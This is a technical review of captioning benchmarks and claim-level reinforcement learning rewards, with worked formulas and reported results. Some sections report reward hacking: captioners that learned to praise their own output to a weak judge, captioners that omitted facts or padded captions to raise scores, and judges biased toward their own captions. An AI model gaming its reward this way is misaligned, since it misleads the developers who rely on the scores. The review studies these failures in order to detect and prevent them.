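*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts objects and needs no model as judge. Annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, even carpets and floors. A program extracts the nouns from a caption and discards any that are not among the benchmark's object words. The benchmark's CHAIR is CHAIRi computed on the remaining nouns, and Cover is the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. A third measure, Hal, is CHAIRs computed over whole captions, meaning the share of captions that contain an absent object. It tends to be worse for captioners that say more. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and much higher Cover (67.1% against 49.4%), but its Hal was also higher (30.7% against 23.6%).

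AMBER's overall score combines CHAIR with results on yes-or-no questions but leaves out Cover, so a captioner can raise it by describing less. The separate figures are more informative. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training against hallucination, reports results for two methods applied to the same small model. Their Hal rates were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 36.7%, but the first covered 66.9% of the objects and the second 76.2%.

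CAPability, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests each of its nearly 11,000 images and videos for one element, such as the color of a particular object, so nobody has to list everything in an image. When an image can contain many elements of the same kind, such as objects, several models list the candidates, a program picks one at random, and people check the annotation. GPT-4 Turbo then judges whether the caption describes the element correctly, wrongly or not at all. Precision is the share of correct descriptions among the captions that mention the element, and recall is their share among all captions. For the number of objects in an image, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a number in 55.3% of its captions and was right in 72.4% of those, so its recall was 40.0%.

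Liu and colleagues also asked the models directly about the same elements. Gemini 1.5 Pro's captions omitted or misdescribed about a quarter of the elements it identified correctly when asked, and for three large open models the share was over 40%. This suggests that a captioner can identify many of the facts it leaves out, and a better reward could plausibly lead it to include them.

DCScore is closest to the *ClaimDiff-RL* procedure. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, split each caption into its smallest self-contained claims, match these with the facts in a human caption, and have GPT-4o check each claim against the image. Their benchmark has 400 images. Precision has its usual meaning, but recall has an unusual formula:

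recall = (matched facts + correct extra claims) / (facts in the human caption + correct extra claims)

If a caption covers 9 of 20 reference facts, its recall is 0.45. Under DCScore, adding five true claims that the human caption lacks raises recall to 14/25 = 0.56, even if all five describe trivial details such as cracks in the pavement. *BalCapRL* uses DCScore for evaluation, but the recall term in its own training reward gives no credit for these additional claims.

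On 500 captions, DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the next best metric. Replacing the human reference captions with GPT-4o's lowered the correlation only to 0.65, but using short COCO-style references lowered it to 0.55. So the amount of detail in a reference seems to matter more here than whether a person wrote it.

The remaining two benchmarks are for video. DREAM-1K, which *Tarsier* (2024) used to test its video captioners, compares events in the caption with events in a reference description. *Tarsier2* (2025) defines recall as the share of the reference's events that follow from the caption. Precision is the share of the caption's events that follow from the reference. The scoring doesn't use the video, so a true event that the reference lacks counts as an error. This may explain why precision is so low even for strong models. *Claim-Level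 Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it seems very unlikely that most of the events the model described never happened.

VCapsBench has human-verified questions about each video. A judge sees only the caption and answers each question yes, no or unanswerable. *RefCaptioner* (2026) defines the coverage rate as 1 minus the share of unanswerable questions. The accuracy rate is the share of all questions answered correctly. The scores that Gao and colleagues report imply that the inconsistency rate is the share of answerable questions answered wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro's captions made 83.1% of the questions answerable, and 15.4% of those answers were wrong, so 70.3% of all questions got a correct answer.

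The rules differ most in how they treat claims that the annotators did not anticipate:

| Benchmark | An invented bicycle | A true detail that the annotations lack |
|---|---|---|
| *ClaimDiff-RL* test set | Adds a hallucination | No effect |
| AMBER | Raises CHAIR if "bicycle" is one of its object words | No effect, unless it is a listed object word that annotators overlooked in this image |
| CAPability | No effect unless it concerns the chosen element | No effect |
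| DCScore | Lowers precision | Raises precision and recall |
| DREAM-1K | Lowers precision, if the caption makes an event of it | Lowers precision, if it is an event |
| VCapsBench | No effect unless a question touches on it | No effect |

A captioner that learns to add true but minor details would score higher on DCScore but lose precision on DREAM-1K. One that learns to invent details not covered by the questions in CAPability and VCapsBench could keep its scores on both unchanged.

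## What training on a single overall score did to captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* ran the most direct test of a holistic reward by training one captioner on several different rewards and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. The captioner was Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model, fine-tuned on captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images. Every reinforcement learning run compared below started from this fine-tuned captioner and used the same 10,000 images. For each image, the captioner wrote eight captions in response to "Please describe this image in detail", and GRPO used their scores to update the model. *ClaimDiff-RL* evaluated all runs at step 200 because the captioners got worse with further training.

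Two of the runs used the holistic 0-to-10 score described earlier, one with a reference caption by Gemini and one without.

### Fewer inventions, more omissions

Both holistic runs quickly reduced hallucinations on the 160-image test, but both also increased the number of missing facts. The training reward rose fast while the captions became much shorter. Omissions and shortening were worse in the run without a reference caption. The paper shows these four trends only as curves, with no table of values for the holistic runs. The curves show the direction of each trend clearly, but they give only a rough idea of how many facts the captioner dropped for each hallucination it avoided.

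The training prompt set no target length, but the captioner omitted more facts even on the test, where it was instructed to write a long caption. It either ignored that instruction or filled the caption with less important content.

The developers do give numbers for CAPability, the benchmark that tests each image for one element. These are F1 scores:

| Element | Before reinforcement learning | Holistic score, with reference | Holistic score, no reference |
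|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Color | 71.0 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| Spatial relation | 57.9 | 57.2 | 55.6 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Written text | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
| Style | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Character identity | 44.5 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Average | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |

CAPability's standard judge is not Gemini, so these results don't depend on Gemini's verdicts the way the 160-image test does. The run without a reference also had a lower average score than the original Qwen model, which averaged 69.0 before any caption training.

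F1 can fall because a captioner makes more mistakes or because it mentions less. Suppose the captioner's stated counts were right 72.4% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's were in CAPability's own tests. An F1 of 44.1 on counting would then mean that it gave a count in about 44% of its captions. With the holistic reward, that share would drop to 34% with a reference and 27% without one. If the captioner dropped its most doubtful counts first, the remaining ones would be more accurate, and the real drop would be larger.

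Counting and character identity had the lowest scores before training, and with a reference they also fell the most. That fits the threshold argument, in which a captioner stops making the kinds of claim it often gets wrong. Spatial relations fit less well, because they had the third-lowest score but lost only 0.7 and 2.3 points. Another possible reason is that scene, style and camera angle take only a few words each and apply to nearly every picture, so even a short caption has room for them.

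The captioner was probably leaving out things it could still see, since training does not seem to have damaged its vision. Its average score on five benchmarks of questions about images rose from 58.2 before reinforcement learning to 61.3 after the holistic run with a reference and 60.1 after the run without one.

Both holistic prompts include a rule to penalize hallucination more than omission, so the rule can't explain why captions omitted more in the run without a reference. A better explanation is that the judge missed more omissions, as it did in the diagnostic test without a human caption. But omissions also increased in the run with a reference, where the judge had a list of things to look for. The rule probably contributed to that increase. The developers did not run a version without the rule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

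The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the holistic score. Its reward rose faster than the claim-level rewards, so by step 200 a holistic run may have been trained too long, while a claim-level run was still improving. A holistic run stopped much earlier might have kept more of its coverage. The curves for hallucinations and missing facts include earlier steps, but the CAPability scores are for step 200 alone.

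### A video captioner that kept its coverage

Gao and colleagues also trained a video captioner on one score for the whole caption, and it lost almost no coverage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on about 78,000 captions written by Gemini 3 Pro, then trained it with GRPO on 8,000 videos, again with eight captions each. The table shows the captioner before and after this GRPO run. For VCapsBench, the table converts the reported accuracy, inconsistency and coverage rates into shares of all questions.

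| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K precision | 31.37 | 36.53 |
| DREAM-1K recall | 38.75 | 38.35 |
| VCapsBench: caption gives the right answer | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| VCapsBench: caption gives a wrong answer | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| VCapsBench: caption gives no answer | 22.5% | 22.7% |

On VCapsBench, wrong answers fell by 0.94 percentage points and unanswerable questions rose by 0.24. That is about one more omission for every four errors avoided, a trade most designers would accept. The larger gain, on DREAM-1K, is harder to interpret because that benchmark counts a true event as an error if the reference lacks it. A captioner could raise its precision there by leaving out real events that the reference writer thought too minor to mention. The drop in wrong answers on VCapsBench suggests that some of the improvement was real, but the drop is small and comes from a single training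 run.

There are several possible reasons why this captioner kept its coverage and the image captioner did not:

- **The prompt.** Gao and colleagues describe their reward only as a scalar for the whole caption and don't publish the prompt. It may not have contained a rule that treats hallucination as worse than omission.
- **The judge.** They don't name the model that gave the holistic score or say whether it saw a reference. A reference made a clear difference in the image experiment, and judges differ in how long they like captions to be.
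- **The measure of coverage.** DREAM-1K checks only events. The image captioner lost mostly counts and identities, and a video captioner could lose these too without any change in event recall. VCapsBench asks about a wider range of details, however, and coverage there was nearly flat as well.
- **The training recipe.** The video run included a KL penalty, which limits drift, and it ended after 125 steps. The description of the image runs mentions no such penalty.
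- **The captioner.** The two Qwen models have different architectures, and a captioner with many easily corrected errors can improve its score without dropping anything.

The prompt seems the most likely cause because it explicitly specifies which error the judge should punish more. But no experiment has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the under-captioning in *ClaimDiff-RL* is good evidence about that prompt and judge but weaker evidence about holistic scores in general.

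### Captions that praise themselves

A third set of holistic runs produced the captioners mentioned at the start, which learned to praise their own output. Huang and colleagues used a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. With a simple prompt, they had it consider whether the caption was accurate, complete and well written, and reply with only a single number from 0 to 10. In one version, the judge also compared the caption with a reference. The researchers trained captioners of three sizes, each on about 50,000 images with four captions per image.

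They evaluated the captioners with CapArena, a benchmark in which a strong model picks the better of two captions of the same image. The judge here was GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each trained captioner beat its own untrained version on 500 images. A rate of 50% would mean no change, and the margin of error is roughly 4 points.

| Captioner size | Judge without a reference | Judge with a reference |
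|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 7.8% |
| 2 billion | 57.2% | 9.0% |

Four of the six runs improved the captions according to GPT-4.1, so even a crude overall score from a small judge can be useful. These win rates don't show how the captioners balanced invented details against missing facts, since CapArena gives one verdict for both. The gains were smaller on a second set of images with captions by GPT-4V, where training without a reference gave win rates of 59.2%, 53.2% and 49.4%, and only the largest captioner clearly improved.

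The other two runs collapsed. On most test images the captioners offered to describe the picture and then wrote sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The praise closely follows the judge's instructions, which cover accuracy, completeness and quality. A captioner can use such a sentence for any image, so GRPO reinforces it far more consistently than a correct detail about one photograph.

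The collapse also affected tasks other than captioning. After training with a reference, the 3-billion-parameter model's average on nine general vision benchmarks fell from 77.6 to 47.3, compared with 71.3 after training without one. Its score on one of them, A-OKVQA, fell from 85.1 to 18.4. Guessing would score about 25 on that benchmark's four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Training with a reference on the second set of images also lowered the average, to 54.6.

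Oddly, the reference made things worse here, though it helped in the image experiment with Gemini. One guess is that the small judge, given a good reference description alongside a caption that claimed to be complete, credited the caption with the reference's content. Gemini would be less likely to make that mistake. The effect of captioner size is also hard to explain. The 7-billion-parameter captioner started as the same model as the judge and did not collapse, while the two smaller captioners did. This may be partly luck, since there was only one run per setting and a captioner has to produce a self-praising sentence by chance before training can reinforce it.

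Forbidding self-praise is not enough to make a good reward. In a later test, Huang and colleagues had the same small judge rate every caption on four general criteria: clarity, conciseness, coherence with informativeness, and the absence of self-evaluative language. The 3-billion-parameter captioner did not collapse, but it beat its untrained version only 55.6% of the time. It won 32.8% of comparisons against human-written captions, about the same as the 34.0% it won before training. None of the four criteria covers whether the caption is true, which may explain much of why training helped so little.

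### Rewarding captions that answer questions

A single score can also make captions too long. A well-documented case is CapRL, the 2025 method that CapRL++ builds on. A strong vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each image, and a language model that cannot see the image answers them from the caption. The reward depends on how many answers are right, not on a judge's opinion. This makes it harder to raise the score with self-praise, because a caption that only praises itself would leave the questions unanswered. But the reward is still one number for the whole caption, and it has its own balance between penalizing invented details and penalizing missing facts.

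Suppose each question has four options. Without help from the caption, the language model guesses correctly 25% of the time. If the caption makes a relevant claim and the language model relies on it, the answer is right with probability p, the chance that the claim is true. Making the claim therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above 0.25. Under a precision reward, the threshold for the café caption was 0.75. A claim that none of the questions cover doesn't affect the score, whether it is true or invented. The captioner isn't given the questions in advance, so its best strategy is to mention as much as it can.

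Ye and colleagues, the developers of BalCapRL, tested the released 3-billion-parameter CapRL captioner against the Qwen model it came from:

| Measure | Before CapRL | After CapRL |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 131 | 403 |
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| CapArena | −34.0 | −50.6 |

The captions became three times as long. The largest improvement was on CaptionQA, which, like CapRL's reward, tests whether a language model can answer multiple-choice questions from the caption alone. DCScore also rose, so many of the added claims were probably correct. But the captioner lost more of its CapArena comparisons, and its score there fell by 16.6 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive length and poorer fluency.

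Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the captions are for. A developer who wants training data may prefer the longer captions, but a blind person listening to a description of a photograph probably would not. Pairwise comparisons gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that the same CapRL captioner beat its untrained version 59.4% of the time on one set of images, but only 45.4% of the time on another, where it lost slightly more often than it won. They also noticed a milder kind of self-praise, in which the captioner often ended with a remark about its training setup rather than the image, such as "This detailed description should provide a pure text model with sufficient information".

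These results don't include a separate count of hallucinations. Ye and colleagues warn that rewarding captions for being useful in answering questions can encourage invented details, and the greater length is also some reason to expect more of them. A caption that makes three times as many claims will contain more false ones unless the share that are wrong falls by at least two thirds.

CapRL++ adds a length penalty, which reduces the reward for every additional claim. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a question asks about some detail, and the captioner is right about such details 85% of the time. Stating the detail adds 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.06 correct answers on average. A guess with a 35% chance of being right adds only 0.01. A penalty equivalent to 0.03 correct answers per claim would make the captioner keep the detail and drop the guess. A penalty of 0.07 would make it drop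 both, and captions would again leave out too much. The penalty is also the same for true and false claims of equal length, so it discourages inventions only to the extent that they are less useful than facts.

### What to watch during training

In all of these failures the captioner was doing what its reward encouraged, so a developer watching only the reward would probably have seen a successful run. Caption length and the two error counts make it possible to tell the failures apart:

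| What the captioner is learning | Reward | Length | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To describe images better | Rises | Changes little | Fall | Fall or stay level |
| To say less | Rises, often quickly | Falls | Fall | Rise |
| To mention everything | Rises | Rises | Probably rise | Probably fall |
| To praise itself | Rises | Can go either way | Fall to almost none | Rise sharply |

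The last row shows why counting hallucinations is not enough to evaluate a captioner. A caption that makes no claims about the image contains no false claims, so a developer who tracked only the reward and the hallucination count would rank the self-praising captioner first.

Caption length is the easiest warning sign to track, because the training code can log it at every step without a judge. A sudden drop early in the run, while the reward is climbing, is a good reason to pause and inspect the captions. The captioner may be omitting facts, but cutting repetition and filler also shortens captions. To find out which is happening, the developer has to count invented details and missing facts on a fixed set of images, with the same prompt each time. The judge should have a reference caption for this, even if the training reward doesn't use one. Small changes may be noise, so a trend over several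 checkpoints is more reliable than the result from one.

The counts are also useful for deciding when to stop training. The latest checkpoint usually has the highest reward, but an earlier one is better if hallucinations have leveled off while missing facts are still rising. Reading a dozen captions at each checkpoint also helps, and would have exposed the self-praise immediately.

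## A reward built from verified differences with a reference caption

Separate error counts can show that a captioner is leaving things out, but training keeps reinforcing the omissions unless the reward includes those counts. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes them. Its judge compares each rollout with a reference caption, lists the differences, checks each one against the image and records what each caption got wrong. A formula then converts the list into a reward for GRPO.

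### What the judge returns

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, the captioner's caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote for the same image. For each difference it fills in a short form:

- the aspect on which the captions differ, such as the number of chairs;
- what each caption claims about it;
- whether the image supports the captioner, the reference, both or neither;
- for each caption, an error type, a brief explanation and a severity level, or a note that there is no error.

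The prompt asks the judge for specific error names such as "count_mismatch" or "text_omission", but there is no fixed list. If a caption has several problems on one point, the judge names only the dominant one. The judge also picks an overall winner, but the reward formulas don't use it.

Severity has three levels. Level 3 is for false claims, including invented objects and wrong counts, identities or relations. Level 2 is for factual details that a caption omits or describes incompletely. Level 1 is for purely stylistic or tonal errors. The levels mostly reflect the kind of error rather than its importance. Inventing a waiter and miscounting the chairs are both level 3, while omitting a waiter is level 2, the same as omitting only his apron.

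The judge uses the reference only to find things to check. Comparing two texts is easier than searching a photograph for everything a caption might have got wrong, but the reference may itself be wrong or incomplete, so the judge checks each difference against the image. The 160-image test works similarly, except that its judge assumes the human caption's facts are correct when counting omissions, while here the judge checks both captions. If the reference invented the menu board, the judge should count the error against the reference and not penalize the captioner for leaving the board out.

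The training form has no equivalent of the test's "ambiguous" label, so if one caption says tea, the other says coffee, and the contents of the cups aren't visible, the judge has to mark both claims as supported or both as wrong.

### From a list of errors to a reward

Suppose the judge finds eight differences between a captioner's description of the café terrace and the reference:

| Aspect | Captioner | Reference | Image supports | Captioner's error | Reference's error |
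|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chairs | Four | Three | Reference | Level 3 | None |
| Menu board | Not mentioned | By the door | Reference | Level 2 | None |
| Cups on the tray | Not mentioned | Two | Reference | Level 2 | None |
| Door | Open | Shut | Captioner | None | Level 3 |
| Table | Beside the chairs | Not mentioned | Captioner | None | Level 2 |
| Awning | Red | Crimson | Both | None | None |
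| Chair material | Wood | Slatted wood | Both | None | None |
| Setting | Outside a café | On a café terrace | Both | None | None |

Each level has a weight, and the default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. The captioner's errors add up to 1.6 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 4.1, and the reference's errors to 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85. Call these sums E_cap and E_ref, and let D be the number of differences and w_max the largest weight. The paper defines two rewards:

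- relative reward = 1/2 − 1/2 × (E_cap − E_ref) / (w_max × D)
- actor-only reward = 1 − E_cap / (w_max × D)

With w_max × D = 1.6 × 8 = 12.8, the relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.25/12.8 ≈ 0.451, slightly below the 0.5 for a caption as good as the reference. The actor-only reward ("actor" is the paper's word for the captioner) is 1 − 4.1/12.8 ≈ 0.680. It would be 1 if the captioner had made no errors and 0 if it had made a level 3 error on every difference.

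The published relative formula also limits the fraction to between −1 and 1, but the limit should never take effect because each caption can have at most one error per difference. A separate penalty lowers either reward for captions that hedge too often.

The relative reward equals half the actor-only reward plus E_ref / (2 × w_max × D). The last term can vary across the eight rollouts in a GRPO group, even though they share one reference, because each rollout exposes different errors in that reference. For example, the reference's omission of the table is exposed only if a rollout mentions the table. The two rewards can therefore rank the rollouts differently. If the last term were the same for every rollout, subtracting the group mean would remove it and the rankings would be identical.

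When the judge finds no differences, the actor-only formula would divide by zero. The developers didn't want to give such captions the maximum reward, because that could favor short or noncommittal captions. Both rewards instead return a fixed neutral value, which the paper does not specify. For the relative reward, 0.5 is the natural choice. For the actor-only reward, no value is obviously right. If the neutral value were 0.5 and the other rollouts averaged 0.68, training would make a caption less likely because it agreed with the reference on every point.

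### Facts that the reference mentions

*ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't say how sure a captioner should be before it states something, but the formulas imply an answer. Take the cups on the tray, and suppose that the number of differences stays at eight whatever the captioner writes. If it leaves the cups out, it has a level 2 error, which costs 1.25. If it gives a number that is right with probability p, the expected cost is 1.6 × (1 − p). Giving a number is better when

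1.6 × (1 − p) < 1.25, or p > 1 − 1.25/1.6 ≈ 0.22.

This holds for both rewards because, when D is fixed, each falls in proportion to the captioner's errors. A captioner that can guess the number of cups correctly one time in four should therefore guess. With equal weights, any guess that might be right is better than omitting the detail, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than an omission. The developers also tried stronger weights (1, 1.5 and 2), which raise the threshold only to 0.25.

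That is a low threshold for a reward that penalizes false claims most heavily, because silence already carries a penalty of 1.25 and a wrong guess adds only 0.35. With the same two weights, the holistic prompt's threshold, h/(h + m), would be 0.56. That formula assumed no penalty for leaving out a claim that would have been false, which is true of a bicycle that may not exist. But the tray does hold some number of cups, and the reference states it, so silence counts as an omission whether or not the captioner's guess would have been right.

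A designer who wants the captioner to state such facts only when it is at least 50% sure needs to penalize a false claim twice as heavily as an omission. For a 75% threshold, the penalty needs to be four times as heavy. With the omission weight at 1.25, the false-claim weight would be 2.5 for the 50% threshold or 5 for the 75% threshold, instead of 1.6.

Two complications can raise the threshold. First, if the captioner gives the right number, the captions no longer differ on that point, so the judge may drop it from the list. In the example, D would fall to 7 and the actor-only threshold would rise to about 0.29, while the relative threshold would stay at 0.22. Second, the judge may overlook omissions, which has a larger effect. If it notices only half of them, the average penalty for an omission is 0.625 and the threshold becomes 0.61.

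### Details that the reference lacks

If the captioner adds something that the reference doesn't mention, the list normally gets longer, so D can't stay fixed. Under the actor-only reward, a true addition leaves E_cap unchanged and a false one raises it by 1.6. In both cases D rises by one. The addition raises the expected reward when

(E_cap + 1.6 × (1 − p)) / (D + 1) < E_cap / D,

which simplifies to p being greater than the current reward. In the example, a further detail needs more than a 68% chance of being right.

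The same rule applies to precision, and the threshold likewise rises as the captioner improves. But the actor-only reward limits how much the captioner can gain by cutting doubtful claims, because removing any fact the reference mentions adds an omission.

The relative reward treats additions more generously. A correct extra detail can count as an omission by the reference, which adds 1.25 to E_ref. The prompt asks for the errors on both sides and treats missing details as errors, so the judge will probably do this often. Here is what one more detail does to the café caption's rewards:

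| | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Caption as it stands | 0.451 | 0.680 |
| With one more true detail | 0.500 | 0.715 |
| With one more false detail | 0.401 | 0.604 |
| Chance of being right at which adding it breaks even | 0.51 | 0.68 |

With the default weights, the break-even chance under the relative reward is about 1.12 times the current reward, or 0.56 for a caption level with the reference. This lower break-even point favors longer captions, and the relative reward produced the longest ones in the developers' runs.

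That depends on how the judge fills in the reference's side of the form. If it confirms the captioner's extra detail but doesn't record that the reference omitted it, the break-even chance in the example rises from 0.51 to 0.90. No addition would then raise the expected reward of a caption that already matches or beats the reference. The same formula can therefore reward or discourage long captions depending on whether the judge records the reference's omissions, which the weights don't control.

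The captioner doesn't see the reference when it writes, so it can't apply one threshold to facts the reference mentions and another to the rest. It can only learn whether including a certain kind of detail raises the reward on average. Reference captions for a photograph of a terrace will usually mention the chairs, so the effective threshold for the number of chairs should be close to 0.22. The threshold for a crack in the pavement, which references rarely mention, should be close to 0.68 under the actor-only reward. If references mention half of all details of some kind, and the captioner is equally accurate about both halves, the threshold in the example is about 0.44.

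Because the reward divides errors by the number of differences, a caption that stays close to the reference can score badly for one omission. Suppose a caption differs from the reference only by leaving out the menu board. Its actor-only reward is 1 − 1.25/1.6 ≈ 0.22. A caption with the same omission and seven harmless differences, such as "crimson" for "red", gets 0.90.

### One number with known weights

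GRPO still receives only one number per caption and reinforces or discourages the whole caption at once. But unlike with a holistic score, the designer can see and change how much a false claim counts relative to an omission. With the default weights, one false claim lowers the reward as much as 1.28 omissions.

The training code can also log the parts of the reward separately. With D fixed, the café captioner's actor-only reward would rise to 0.777 if it mentioned the menu board, or to 0.805 if it instead corrected the number of chairs. Developers can't tell which kind of improvement is happening from a curve of average reward over thousands of captions, but they can from the average numbers of level 2 and level 3 errors. The developers also track the reference's weighted errors during training. An increase in these errors could mean that the captioner is mentioning more true details that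 the reference lacks.

A developer who stores the judge's verdicts can try other weights on the same captions without calling the judge again. With equal weights, the café caption's rewards would be 0.438 and 0.625. Recalculating rewards this way shows how new weights would rank existing captions, but not what a captioner trained on those weights would write.

The judge still sets some of the weighting implicitly, because it decides what counts as one difference. If it lists the missing menu board as a single omission, the captioner loses 1.25. If it lists the board, its position and its lettering separately, the captioner loses 3.75, although D rises too. The judge also assigns the severity levels, and a vague phrase such as "some chairs" could reasonably be rated level 2 or not counted as an error. Designers should log the number of differences per caption and read a sample of the lists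 before relying on the weights.

### Errors that the comparison misses

The judge may never check a fact that is missing from the reference. If both captions leave out the waiter, the judge has no difference to list, and the captioner loses nothing. If the reference covers 15 of the terrace's 20 salient facts, a captioner can omit the other five without penalty under either reward. It could gain by mentioning them correctly, but only if it is sure enough to pass the higher thresholds for additions.

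Shared false claims are a more serious gap. If both captions wrongly place a bicycle against the wall, there is no difference for the judge to verify. Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

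Those were text questions, but the captioner in *ClaimDiff-RL* is especially likely to share Gemini's errors because it was trained to imitate Gemini's captions, on images from the same pool as the reinforcement learning set. A claim that Gemini tends to invent could therefore appear in the reference and in all eight rollouts. Even if the judge listed it, every rollout would receive the same penalty, which would give GRPO little training signal.

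When the captions disagree, the judge may favor the reference because Gemini wrote it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and score each other's work. They standardized the scores so that a model wouldn't appear biased just because its captions were good. All 12 models favored their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own captions 1.84 standard deviations above the average judge's rating, and 2.64 above it when the judges also saw human reference captions. It once gave full marks to its own caption even though the caption described wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there.

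The study tested an older Gemini and measured bias in overall scores. A judge that checks a specific claim may well be less biased, so we can't infer much from these figures about the size of the problem in *ClaimDiff-RL*. But one biased verdict can penalize the captioner for a correct observation. If the judge wrongly accepted the reference's claim that the café door is shut, it would assign a level 3 error to the captioner instead of the reference. The relative reward would drop from 0.451 to 0.326, and the actor-only reward from 0.680 to 0.555.

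*Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a similar failure in text question answering, where a judge first answers each question itself and then uses its answer as a reference. This helps when the judge's answer is right, but when it is wrong, the judge can mark down correct answers that disagree with it. Using a different model to write the reference captions would probably reduce both problems, because its mistakes would be less likely to match those of the captioner and the judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* does not test this.

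### The cost of a longer verdict

The claim-level judge's output costs more because it writes a form for every difference instead of a score and one sentence. Google charges $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the successor to the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*. If a form takes about 100 tokens and a holistic verdict about 30, forms for eight differences cost just under one cent, compared with about 0.04 cents for the holistic verdict.

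The difference is affordable for a small run. At eight captions per image, 200 training steps with 32 images each produce 51,200 captions, for which the forms would cost about $490 and the scores about $18. For the two million images in the fine-tuning stage, the forms would cost about $154,000 and the scores about $5,800. These estimates exclude the input and any hidden reasoning, which Google also bills as output.

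The developers suggest several ways to save money, including using smaller specialized judges, running the full comparison only on uncertain or especially useful captions, and storing the analysis of the reference so that the judge doesn't repeat it for every rollout. Storing the analysis could also make the reward more consistent. At present, the judge might mark the reference's shut door as an error in one comparison but not in the next, which would give two rollouts different relative rewards for no good reason.

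Anyone repeating the experiment will probably need a different judge, because Google planned to shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 2026, according to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on its developer forum. A new judge may split captions into more or fewer differences and assign severity levels differently, so the same weights may lead to a different balance between invented details and missing facts.

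## Rewards with separate terms for correctness and coverage

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* lists only the points on which two captions differ, so it may never check a false claim that both contain. In the other main design, one model splits the caption into claims, a vision-language model checks every claim against the image, and a third step matches the claims to those in a reference caption. The precision term is the share of the caption's claims that pass the check, and the recall term is the share of the reference's claims that have a match in the caption.

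*Painting with Words*, the 2025 paper that introduced DCScore, also introduced FeedQuill, the forerunner of these methods. According to Ye and colleagues, whose BalCapRL builds on the same idea, FeedQuill splits captions into claims, checks them with vision-language models, and relies on two separately trained reward models. It raised the DCScore of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, from 23.0 to 34.5. DCScore measures precision and recall over claims, so the gain mostly confirms that the captioner learned what it was rewarded for. BalCapRL replaces the reward models with a judge that examines every caption directly, which is simpler to build but slower and more expensive to run.

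### How CuRe scores a caption

Gao and colleagues trained their video captioner with a reward of this kind, called Claim-Level Rubric Rewards, or CuRe. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro writes one reference caption for each training video and splits it into claims. During training, a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, splits each rollout into claims and sorts them into ten categories, such as entities, attributes and actions. It then labels each claim as supported by the video, contradicted by it, or uncertain. Only supported claims earn credit, so a guess about what is in a closed cup lowers precision even though the video can't disprove it. The model then pairs supported claims with reference claims in the same category, using each claim at most once.

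Because the check comes before the matching, a captioner gains nothing by repeating an invented detail from the reference, provided the checking model catches it. However, the reference's own claims are not checked. If Gemini's reference includes a menu board that isn't in the video, every truthful caption of that video loses a little recall.

For one category, let C be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number that also match a reference claim, and R the number of reference claims. The basic version of the reward uses the usual definitions:

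- precision = S / C
- recall = M / R

CuRe changes how both terms treat correct claims that the reference lacks. Let E = S − M be the number of these extra claims. Each gets half credit:

- precision = (M + 0.5 × E) / C
- recall = (M + 0.5 × E′) / (R + 0.5 × E′)

E′ is E with a cap: it cannot exceed R − M, the number of reference claims that the caption still lacks.

Suppose a video shows the café terrace, and the reference names eight entities. The caption names 12. Six match the reference. Four others (a planter, a lamp, a bench and an ashtray) are in the video but not in the reference, and the last two (a dog and a bicycle) are invented. So C = 12, S = 10, M = 6, R = 8 and E = 4. The caption omits two of the reference's entities, so E′ = 2.

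- Basic precision is 10/12 ≈ 0.83, and CuRe precision is (6 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.67.
- Basic recall is 6/8 = 0.75, and CuRe recall is (6 + 1)/(8 + 1) ≈ 0.78.

The reward gives precision a weight of 0.7 and recall a weight of 0.3. If this were the only category, the caption would score 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.778 = 0.70. One more claim would change the score as follows:

| The caption adds an entity that is | Precision | Recall | Reward |
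|---|---|---|---|
| (no addition) | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| In the video and in the reference | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.749 |
| In the video but not in the reference | 0.654 | 0.778 | 0.691 |
| Not in the video | 0.615 | 0.778 | 0.664 |

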